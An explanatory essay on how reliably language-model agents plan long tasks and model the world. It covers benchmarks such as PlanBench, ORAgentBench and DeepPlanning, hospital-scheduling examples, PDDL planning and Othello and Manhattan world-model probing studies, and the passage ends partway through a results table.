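# How reliably AI systems plan over long tasks and model the world, and what critical applications would require

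## What planning, world models and reliability mean for language models

Planning means choosing in advance a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. For decades computer scientists wrote planning programs that needed a formal description of every object in the task, every permitted action and everything each action changes. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can plan from a few sentences of ordinary prose, and companies now let such models carry out the plans too. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first such systems that write and run software to around 2023, and their wide use to early 2025. As of late 2026, the best of them often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also fail, sometimes on a job they got right the day before, and people who run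 hospitals or power plants need to know how often, how badly and with how much warning.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. To write, the model draws a token at random from its predicted distribution, adds it to the input and repeats. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning this way before answering. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce different results. Using the model doesn't change its parameters, so, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, it keeps no memory from one conversation to the next unless another program saves notes and feeds them back in.

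On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, runs it in a loop and treats some of its text as commands. The harness lists the tools the model may use (query a database, run a program, send a message), and the model calls one by writing its name and the details in a fixed format. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies this scheme to robots, presents the whole loop in a few lines of code. At each turn, the harness gathers the context, the model reads it and picks an action, and the harness executes the action and adds the result to the context. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The full record of one run, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order, is called a trajectory.

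Under the stopping rule, the job ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is complete. The robot design guards against this because the model doesn't decide whether to run the tool that evaluates the outcome. Such design choices affect results a good deal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Scores for "how well a model plans" nearly always measure the model and harness together.

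An agent managing a hospital's operating rooms might learn at 9:40 that an emergency patient needs surgery before noon. It plans to confirm that Room 3 will be free at 10:30, book the emergency there, move the hernia repair due in that room to Room 5 at 13:00, and notify the ward and both surgeons. It checks Room 3 first and finds that the operation there is running fifty minutes late, so it changes the plan to use Room 2, which comes free at 10:45. But Room 2's anaesthetist goes off shift at eleven, so the agent has to find another one before it can move anything else. It keeps checking and revising until it concludes, correctly or not, that the rooms, staff and beds fit together again.

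### Plans, states and world models

The state is everything about the hospital at one moment that affects what can happen next, including which rooms are in use, how far along each operation is, who is on shift, how many recovery beds are free, and where the one robotic scope is. The agent sees only records of the state, some of which are old.

A world model is a system's internal account of which states exist and how actions change them. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, \rho_0)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\rho_0$ is a probability distribution over possible starting states. The transition function $T$ contains most of the knowledge. Given a state and an action, it returns a probability for each state that might follow. For the hospital, it has to return probabilities because nobody knows exactly how long an operation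 will take. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) notes that durations vary substantially and are often right-skewed, with some operations running far over. Planning with a world model means applying $T$ repeatedly. The system simulates an action from the present state, takes a likely next state, and simulates another action from there. It starts to act only once a simulated sequence reaches the goal.

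Rescheduling the day is a long-horizon task, meaning that it takes many dependent steps and early choices limit later ones. Chen and colleagues measure a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires. They distinguish this from two properties that are often given the same name: long context, which is how much text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory, which is whether information from one step or session remains available later. The hospital's entire schedule might fit on a page, well within any model's context, but rescheduling it would still be a long-horizon task. The task is hard because the steps affect each other. The surgery-scheduling study describes how small overruns early in the day delay every later case in the same room, until the last patients lose their slots.

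An agent can reason soundly and still fail if its picture of the state is wrong. Suppose the database lists the robotic scope as available because the technician who took it for sterilisation has not logged it yet. The agent finds that a room, a surgeon and the scope are all free at 10:30, when a patient needs them, and books the operation. Each step of its reasoning is valid, but the scope is missing when the patient arrives. Thinking for longer would not have helped, because nothing in the agent's context showed that the scope had been taken. The agent could have learned this only from a new observation.

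An agent can also get the rules wrong when all its facts are correct. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 tasks from operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation. One task, similar to the hospital example above, was to plan a week of elective surgery with 36 cases, 12 blocks of operating-room time and uncertain durations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an optimisation program, ran it until the solver had proved the result optimal, scheduled 34 of the 36 cases and reported no errors. The benchmark's hidden checker found that on the third day, two patients in different rooms were both due to start at minute 15 and both needed the hospital's only robotic scope. The agent's program limited how often the scope could be used per day and allowed for turnaround between cases within a room, but it had no rule against two rooms using the scope at the same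 time. The solver's proof therefore applied only to a version of the problem without that rule. The agent then checked the schedule block by block, but its checks left out the same rule. On the same task, GPT-5.3-Codex also scheduled 34 cases and broke no rules.

In a shipping task from the same benchmark, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had to revise a plan without changing any booking that was already frozen. It correctly stated that departures on day 8 were frozen, but then wrote a test for frozen bookings that covered only earlier days, so it rejected two accepted bookings due to sail on day 8. Reading an agent's written reasoning is therefore a weak check, because the agent can describe the state correctly there and still get it wrong in the program that produces the plan.

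Across all the agents, Li and colleagues traced 54.8% of failed runs to how the agent had modelled the problem, a step that comes before the solver's strength matters. They tested models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for the newest ones. But the same problem can affect any planner, because a planner can only account for the constraints that its model of the world contains.

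### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Language models already show a fair amount of capability in hospital scheduling. In *Automating Rule-Compliant and Equitable Call Schedules for Orthopedic Surgery Residents*, a simulation-based study by Vivekanantha, Bouchard and colleagues, GPT-5.2 took minutes and less than a dollar to produce on-call rosters that followed the rules. That problem was static, meaning that the facts did not change while the model worked. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) tried a harder setting with realistic clinical constraints, and checked whether the model would recognise an impossible request. However, its simulation left out urgent additions, emergency replanning and machine breakdowns, which are the events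 for which a hospital would want a rescheduling agent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. The definition draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control. In the hospital, a consistent agent would produce the same outcome each time it was given the same morning and the same data. A robust agent copes when the coordinator writes "bump the hernia" instead of the test's "postpone the hernia repair", or when the database returns its columns in a different order. If an agent is predictable, the schedules it rates as 80% likely to work should work about 80% of the time, and it should give its low ratings to the schedules that turn out wrong. The last component, which the paper calls safety in a narrow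 sense, is how serious a failure is, such as whether it delays an operation or kills a patient. The paper treats all of this as independent of raw capability, so a brilliant system can be more erratic than a modest one working within its range.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable or how serious they are. Two agents might each get 90 of 100 test cases right. If the first fails on the same ten every time, and all ten involve shared equipment, the hospital can send such cases to a person and let the agent handle the others. If the second fails on a different ten each time the test is repeated, with no pattern, a person has to check every schedule. In a week with twenty changes, the hospital should expect about two bad schedules without knowing which two. To measure reliability, testers therefore run each task several times and count how often every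 attempt succeeds, which is stricter than counting how often at least one does. The average also counts a needless twenty-minute wait and a double-booked scope as one failure each.

### Advising and acting alone

How much unreliability a user can tolerate depends on what the system is for. A critical application is one in which a failure can kill, injure or cause large and irreversible damage, such as flying an aircraft or setting a drug dose. Regulators and standards bodies in these fields set limits on failure rates that are far too low for a test of a few hundred tasks to confirm. Even office work such as operating-room scheduling is a critical application when the schedule decides who gets surgery in time.

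The same agent can propose a change to that schedule for a coordinator to review and approve, or it can send the change straight to the wards. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be more reliable when they have more autonomy, because a reviewer catches some of the errors in the first arrangement and nobody does in the second. They give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This difference also helps explain how coding assistants spread so widely despite making many mistakes.

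Clinicians have reached a similar view. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) want scheduling systems to run first in "shadow mode", where their recommendations don't affect care, and want clinical, anaesthesia and nursing coordinators to keep the authority to reprioritise patients. They say autonomous scheduling needs substantially stronger evaluation than a dashboard that predicts how long a case will take. Little such evaluation exists, as their review found no prospective deployment and only one study of a complete scheduling system, which ran in simulation. In that study, a scheduler that learned by trial and error cut total delay by 42.9%, but they warn hospitals not to budget for savings on the basis of that result.

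Human review has limits too. A coordinator who received the Claude schedule would have seen a proof of optimality and a report of no errors, and could have found the clash only by comparing start times and equipment across rooms. Haimovich and Fazel write that human oversight is necessary, "but supervision alone does not establish safety."

### The dispute in its current form

Some researchers think language models lack something that planning requires. The best-known is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models as a separate kind of AI. At a Paris conference in July, LeCun argued that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul in October, he granted that they excel at programming and mathematics,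 where the sequences are predictable, but pointed out that no company has a fully self-driving car, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (IT之家, 2026, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). The argument is strongest for perception and movement. A scheduling agent works from text and tables, which language models handle well, but the tables describe a physical place where things happen that nobody records.

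Others hold that language models already have this ability. They can point to the length of the jobs that agents now finish, and to formal planning problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that lets a program check each plan), on which the best models now roughly match specialised planners. There is also a theoretical argument. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a model trained to predict sequences of states and actions can learn both what an action leads to and which action to take, and that which of the two it predicts depends only on what comes first in the sequence. On that view, a separate world model is optional. *From Tokens to States* goes further and classes every language model as a world model by definition, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending that token to the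 text as the transition. This definition is valid but settles little because, as the paper acknowledges, the transition is trivial. Appending the words "the scope is free" to a text does not free the scope, and only experiments can show whether the text continues to match what is happening in the hospital.

Experiments so far partly support both sides of the debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns without grasping what they describe. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) calls this debate still central to the field. It cites evidence that the models form internal representations of game boards and geography, but also evidence that they lose track of states over many steps. *WMLLM* (2026) describes the literature similarly, reporting that language models predict well over short horizons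 but have limited reliability and consistency over long ones unless developers add structure or supervision.

Rabanser and colleagues take a third position, which largely sets aside what happens inside the model. They argue that we lack evidence about how agents fail and a bound on the harm when they do. On their account, reliability needs separate study even for very capable models, unless a model never errs and is therefore consistent by definition. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ in the way the two scheduling agents did, and one may be safe to use behind guardrails while the other is not. This seems right, and it makes their position the most practical of the three. A hospital manager doesn't have to settle whether the agent "really" has a world model, but does need to know how often it gets the state of the wards wrong on that hospital's own data, and to limit the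 damage when it does.

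## How well language models produce valid plans

Researchers who want a clearer test of planning use classical planning problems, in which the planner knows every relevant fact from the start, each action has exactly one result, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. Real hospital wards don't meet these conditions, but a program can check any plan for a classical problem and identify the step at which it fails. Hospital schedules are harder to check reliably because someone has to write the checker by hand and may leave out a rule.

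### A planning problem in PDDL

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. PDDL splits the description into a domain file with the general rules and a task file with one particular situation. These are the main parts of a small delivery problem:

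```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))

(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?a ?b - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?a) (road ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?b) (not (at ?t ?a))))

(:init (at truck1 paris) (at parcel lyon)
       (road paris lyon) (road lyon paris)
       (road paris lille) (road lille paris))
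(:goal (at parcel lille))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders for objects. A third action, `unload`, reverses `load`. PDDL treats every fact missing from the initial state as false, so this world has no direct road from Lyon to Lille.

| Step | Plan A | Result | Plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive Paris to Lyon | truck in Lyon | drive Paris to Lyon | truck in Lyon |
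| 2 | load parcel | parcel in truck | load parcel | parcel in truck |
| 3 | drive Lyon to Paris | truck in Paris | drive Lyon to Lille | rejected: no such road |
| 4 | drive Paris to Lille | truck in Lille | unload parcel | not checked |
| 5 | unload parcel | parcel in Lille, goal met | | |

VAL, the standard validator, checks the preconditions of the first action against the initial state, applies the action's effects, and moves on to the next action. It rejects Plan B at step 3 because `(road lyon lille)` is missing from the state. A plan can also fail because it doesn't reach the goal, even if every action is legal. If Plan A stopped after step 4, for example, the parcel would still be in the truck.

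*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a task as a tuple $\langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$ of states, actions, a transition function, an initial state and a set of goal states. The hospital's transition function had to give probabilities, but here $\gamma(s,a)$ gives a single next state, or has no value if the preconditions of $a$ fail in $s$. A plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ is executable if every $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ exists, and valid if $s_T$ is also in $G$.

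Checking a plan takes little computation, but finding one can take a great deal. The delivery problem has only 12 states, since the truck can be in three places and the parcel in four. With ten trucks, a hundred parcels and twenty cities, there are more than $10^{160}$ states. Planning programs can't list them all, so they search selectively, using estimates of how far each state is from the goal.

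A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Typical planners are sound because they chain together only actions whose preconditions hold, and stop only at a goal state. Soundness guarantees only that a plan follows the rules in the description, as the double-booked surgical scope showed. A language model is neither sound nor complete. It writes the plan token by token, with no guarantee that each step is possible in the state produced by the steps before it.

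### Early failures and the renaming test

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) is a set of test problems based on the kinds of domain used in the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. Most earlier claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. The most cited domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time between a table and stacks.

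Early results were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. Given one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206. Its average across the domains tested was about 12%. Human volunteers did much better on the same kind of problem. The team, which included Subbarao Kambhampati, the best-known sceptic of language models' ability to plan, also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, after which it solved 20%.

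The researchers then disguised the problems by changing the names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives an example of this kind of disguise in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony", so one rule reads "I can only attack or feast one object at a time." The puzzle is otherwise identical, and a planning program solves it just as fast. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 206 to 26. With random strings for names and no worked example, it solved none. The model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, which had extra training as a planner, also scored zero on disguised problems and tended to answer with ordinary Blocksworld moves. These results strongly suggest that the models rely heavily on remembered text about blocks.

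Models that reason in writing before they answer plan better than earlier language models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random names. Its success rate fell to about 24% on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 small problems in about an eighth of a second each, while o1-preview took around 40 seconds per problem.

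PlanBench no longer separates the best models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averages about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of which are disguised. GPT-5-mini averages 77% on the same sets, and its scores vary widely from one set to another.

### The 360-task comparison

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) provides the strongest evidence that language models can now plan. The study generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. These tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems stop at 5 blocks and 16 steps, while the new ones go up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps.

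Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, even if it was longer than necessary. For comparison, three planning programs each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

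| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
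| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best planning program solved 234, a thin margin given a single attempt per task. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks when they were disguised than when they were in plain language, which is probably luck, and a few differences of that size would erase its lead. Picking the best of the three planning programs for each domain would also solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. It is fair to call Gemini and the best program about level, which is still remarkable given that GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

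The totals don't show how much results vary by domain. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up samples, photographs and transmissions, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. All three planning programs solved every elevator task, but Gemini missed nine. Those tasks involve up to 470 passengers, so their length may be the reason.

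Renaming still reduces the number of tasks models solve, but by much less than it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 tasks, or about 6%, when random strings replaced every name, while GPT-5 lost 26% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. In its written reasoning, Gemini identified the original domain from the structure of the rules alone in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. It lost a net seven tasks in each group, from 104 solved in the domains it recognised and 141 in the others. If its success on renamed tasks depended mainly on recognising the domain and relying on what it remembered, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise.

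Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Some plans were longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks from scratch, which always works but takes extra moves. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, which requires the shortest plan, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

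The models also need far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and disguised tasks sometimes pushed Gemini to its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A company that already has its problem in PDDL has little reason to use a language model, whose appeal lies in problems that nobody has written in PDDL.

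### What the user gets when planning fails

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu each left about a third of the 360 tasks unsolved (115 and 126), but their failures affect users differently. When Scorpion Maidu runs out of time, it returns no plan, so a dispatcher knows to phone someone. A language model may return a complete, neatly formatted list of 300 steps in which step 212 uses a road that doesn't exist. Gemini's 245 solved tasks include only those whose plans passed the validator VAL. Without a validator, the dispatcher couldn't tell the good plans from the bad ones.

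Language models rarely decline to answer. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates of Blocksworld without changing the underlying problem. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary vocabulary to 40% when every predicate had a new name. The model never refused a problem, but it produced more malformed and illegal actions.

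Language models can fail to recognize that a goal is impossible. By contrast, a complete planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without meeting the goal. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with contradictory goals. It called 27 unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54. It also wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when the names were random.

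Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues repeated the test with models that read an ordinary English description of each task, while a hidden PDDL version determined whether each action was legal. The models recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of episodes. They were relatively old and small, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so that figure is not a reliable estimate for the best current models. It is still a reason to test impossible requests separately, because a benchmark with only solvable tasks cannot reveal this failure.

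In the same study, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models had to write out the whole plan in advance. When they worked as agents, taking one action at a time through tools, the best score was 40%. In principle the agents had no disadvantage, because they could read the task, work out a full plan as before and then carry it out. They also had enough calls to inspect the state before every step of a shortest plan, but they mostly acted without doing so. Most of the failures came from illegal actions, which ended the episode at once, as they might in an industrial plant or a hospital ward.

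### Why other tests give lower scores

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to move in one direction the right number of times. Yet DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B did steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they mostly failed on the longest corridors. At first, this seems to contradict the 360-task result.

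Monti and colleagues trace most of the errors to counting. The models saw the corridor as a drawing made of typed characters and had to count a long run of identical symbols to find its length. In a PDDL version of Sokoban, every square has its own name and the file lists which squares adjoin, so a model doesn't have to count symbols. A single extra move also made an answer wrong, and the models often hit their 32,768-token cap while repeating themselves. They were also weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro or the full GPT-5.

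So the 25-move figure is a poor estimate of how far ahead language models can plan, but it does show that a simple perceptual error can ruin an otherwise trivial plan. Letting GPT-5-mini pass the problem to a planning program improved results only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner then solved correctly.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks closer to office work. Agents must plan trips of several days, minute by minute, and fill shopping carts at the lowest total price. They have to look up the facts themselves, and the tasks include pitfalls that they can find only by searching, such as a museum that closes on the planned day or a coupon that makes the more expensive item cheaper overall. GPT-5.2, the leader in January 2026, passed 88.5% of the common-sense checks on its travel plans and met all of the traveller's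 personal requests in 83.3% of the plans. Only 35% of the plans were right in every respect.

Most of that gap arises because a flawless plan must pass every check. Each travel plan faces eight groups of common-sense checks and one all-or-nothing check on the personal requests. With pass rates of 88.5% on each common-sense group and 83.3% on the personal requests, the share of flawless plans would be about $0.885^8 \times 0.833$, or 31%, if errors were independent. That is close to what GPT-5.2 achieved.

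Newer scores on the leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* site, which added models in March 2026, complicate this. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on both partial scores, with 86.1% and 80.3%, but 61.5% of its trips were flawless. If its errors were independent, only about 24% would have been. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of plans, whereas GPT-5.2 made a few mistakes in most of its plans. Concentrated mistakes are much better for a traveller or a hospital, so ranking the two models by their average partial scores would have put them in the wrong order.

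On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.2 stayed ahead, getting 61.4% of carts exactly right, compared with 56.2% for Claude. The March version also included revisions to some of these tasks and corrections to the answer key. GPT-5.2 had scored 54.2% before those changes, so a difference of a few points means little here.

Zhang and colleagues also read 140 failed runs by the older Claude Opus 4.5. The most common failures were in combining the parts of a plan, such as scheduling overlapping appointments or choosing a combination of coupons that missed the lowest price. Other failures were more basic, such as booking four seats on a flight that had two left, or looking up a price of 100 yuan and writing 150 in the plan. These more basic errors can't occur in the 360-task comparison, where the prompt already contains every fact.

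Models did better on long plans in *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025), a test set in a role-playing game. They had to choose equipment, gather materials, craft the items and defeat a monster, all from a single plan written in advance. Grok-4 succeeded on 91.7% of the 180 base tasks and GPT-5 on 83.9%, although most of the 25 models stayed below 50%. The hardest base tasks took several hundred actions but contained only about 39 distinct milestones, and the models wrote their plans as Python code, in which one line can repeat an action many times. The number of actions in a plan is therefore a weak guide to how much planning it took.

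Anokhin and colleagues added a new kind of dependency to their tasks by requiring the character to practise each craft before making advanced items. GPT-5's success rate fell from 55% on the hardest base tasks to 15% with this requirement, and Grok-4's fell from 80% to 65%. The stronger models failed more often at choosing the right equipment, which requires comparing many combinations, than at carrying out the choice.

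### One planning ability or two

That split between choosing and executing resembles a more general finding. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether "planning" is one skill at all. They used ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, and borrowed a statistical method from educational testing that infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The best fit had two abilities that multiply:

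$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much of each the question requires, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 95% and 10%, the model answers correctly less than 10% of the time.

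Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out whether an action is legal now and what it would change, such as knowing that the truck in the delivery problem can drive from Paris to Lyon. Structural enumeration is reasoning about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions could bring about a given fact, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. In the delivery problem, one such fact is that the truck is in Lyon. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but structural enumeration stayed roughly flat.

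The statistical evidence for two abilities rather than one is modest. The two-ability model predicted held-out answers correctly 86.1% of the time, against 84.7% for the single-ability model. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are more convincing. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the reachable facts, its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 56.9% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce that list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. The final answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct.

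The models were all open-weight and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the flat line may not extend to Gemini 3.1 Pro or newer models. Still, the distinction would help reconcile the scores. A model can solve a large Blocksworld task by following a safe recipe and keeping careful track of the blocks, without comparing alternatives. Finding the cheapest cart or the best equipment requires comparing many alternatives, and declaring a goal impossible requires ruling out all of them. If frontier models are still weak at this, the 245 solved tasks overstate what a user can expect on problems with no recipe. Corrêa and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether they are, because it awards points only for valid plans, and an impossible task has none.

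## Whether language models learn a consistent model of their world

A language model could produce a valid plan of several hundred steps in two ways. It might keep an internal record of the state and update it after each action, as a planning program does, or it might rely on many separate rules of thumb that each give the right next step in familiar situations. Both methods can score equally well on a test, and the difference shows only in unusual situations. Researchers have looked for this difference in small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely.

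### Reading a board from inside a network

The best-known evidence that language models represent the state of their world internally comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs that lie between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

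Memory of past games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model with no games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not been trained on.

The team used probes to test whether the network represented the board. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate, much simpler program trained to predict a fact from those numbers, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from training.

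Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly at first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the labels "mine" and "yours", linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right.

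A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Both teams therefore edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Without an edit, the network's predictions had an average of 2.7 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. After the edit by Nanda and colleagues, the average was 0.10. This is strong evidence that the encoded board affects the predicted moves.

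Even in Othello-GPT, the internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain how the network chooses moves. Late in a game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a shortcut that works on nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Still, the main result extends beyond this one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

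### A stricter test, worked by hand

A model's ability to produce legal next moves is weaker evidence that it has learned a model of the game than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

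Their own test treats the world as a finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each permitted event. For example, in a recovery ward with three beds, the state is the number of patients, from 0 to 3, and the events are an admission (A) and a discharge (D). An admission is impossible when the ward is full, and a discharge is impossible when it is empty.

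Both events are possible with either one or two patients, so testing only the next event can't distinguish these states. Testing the next two events can, because only a ward with one patient has room for two more. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of events is possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call the set of these sequences, each ending at the first event that only one state permits, the boundary between the states. For one patient against two, the boundary includes AA and longer sequences such as ADAA.

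The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model allows the right continuations after each of two histories that end in different states. The table shows both tests applied to two faulty models of the ward.

| Events so far | Patients now | Room for two more? | Model that always allows both events | Model that ignores discharges |
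|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, A, D | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| A, A | 2 | no | yes | no |

The model that always allows both events passes the compression test because it treats the first two histories alike, but it fails to distinguish one patient from two. The model that ignores discharges does distinguish one patient from two, but it fails the compression test because it gives different answers for the first two histories, although both leave one patient in the ward.

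### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on driving directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks. The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones that still left a valid route to the destination.

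| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of true boundary found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

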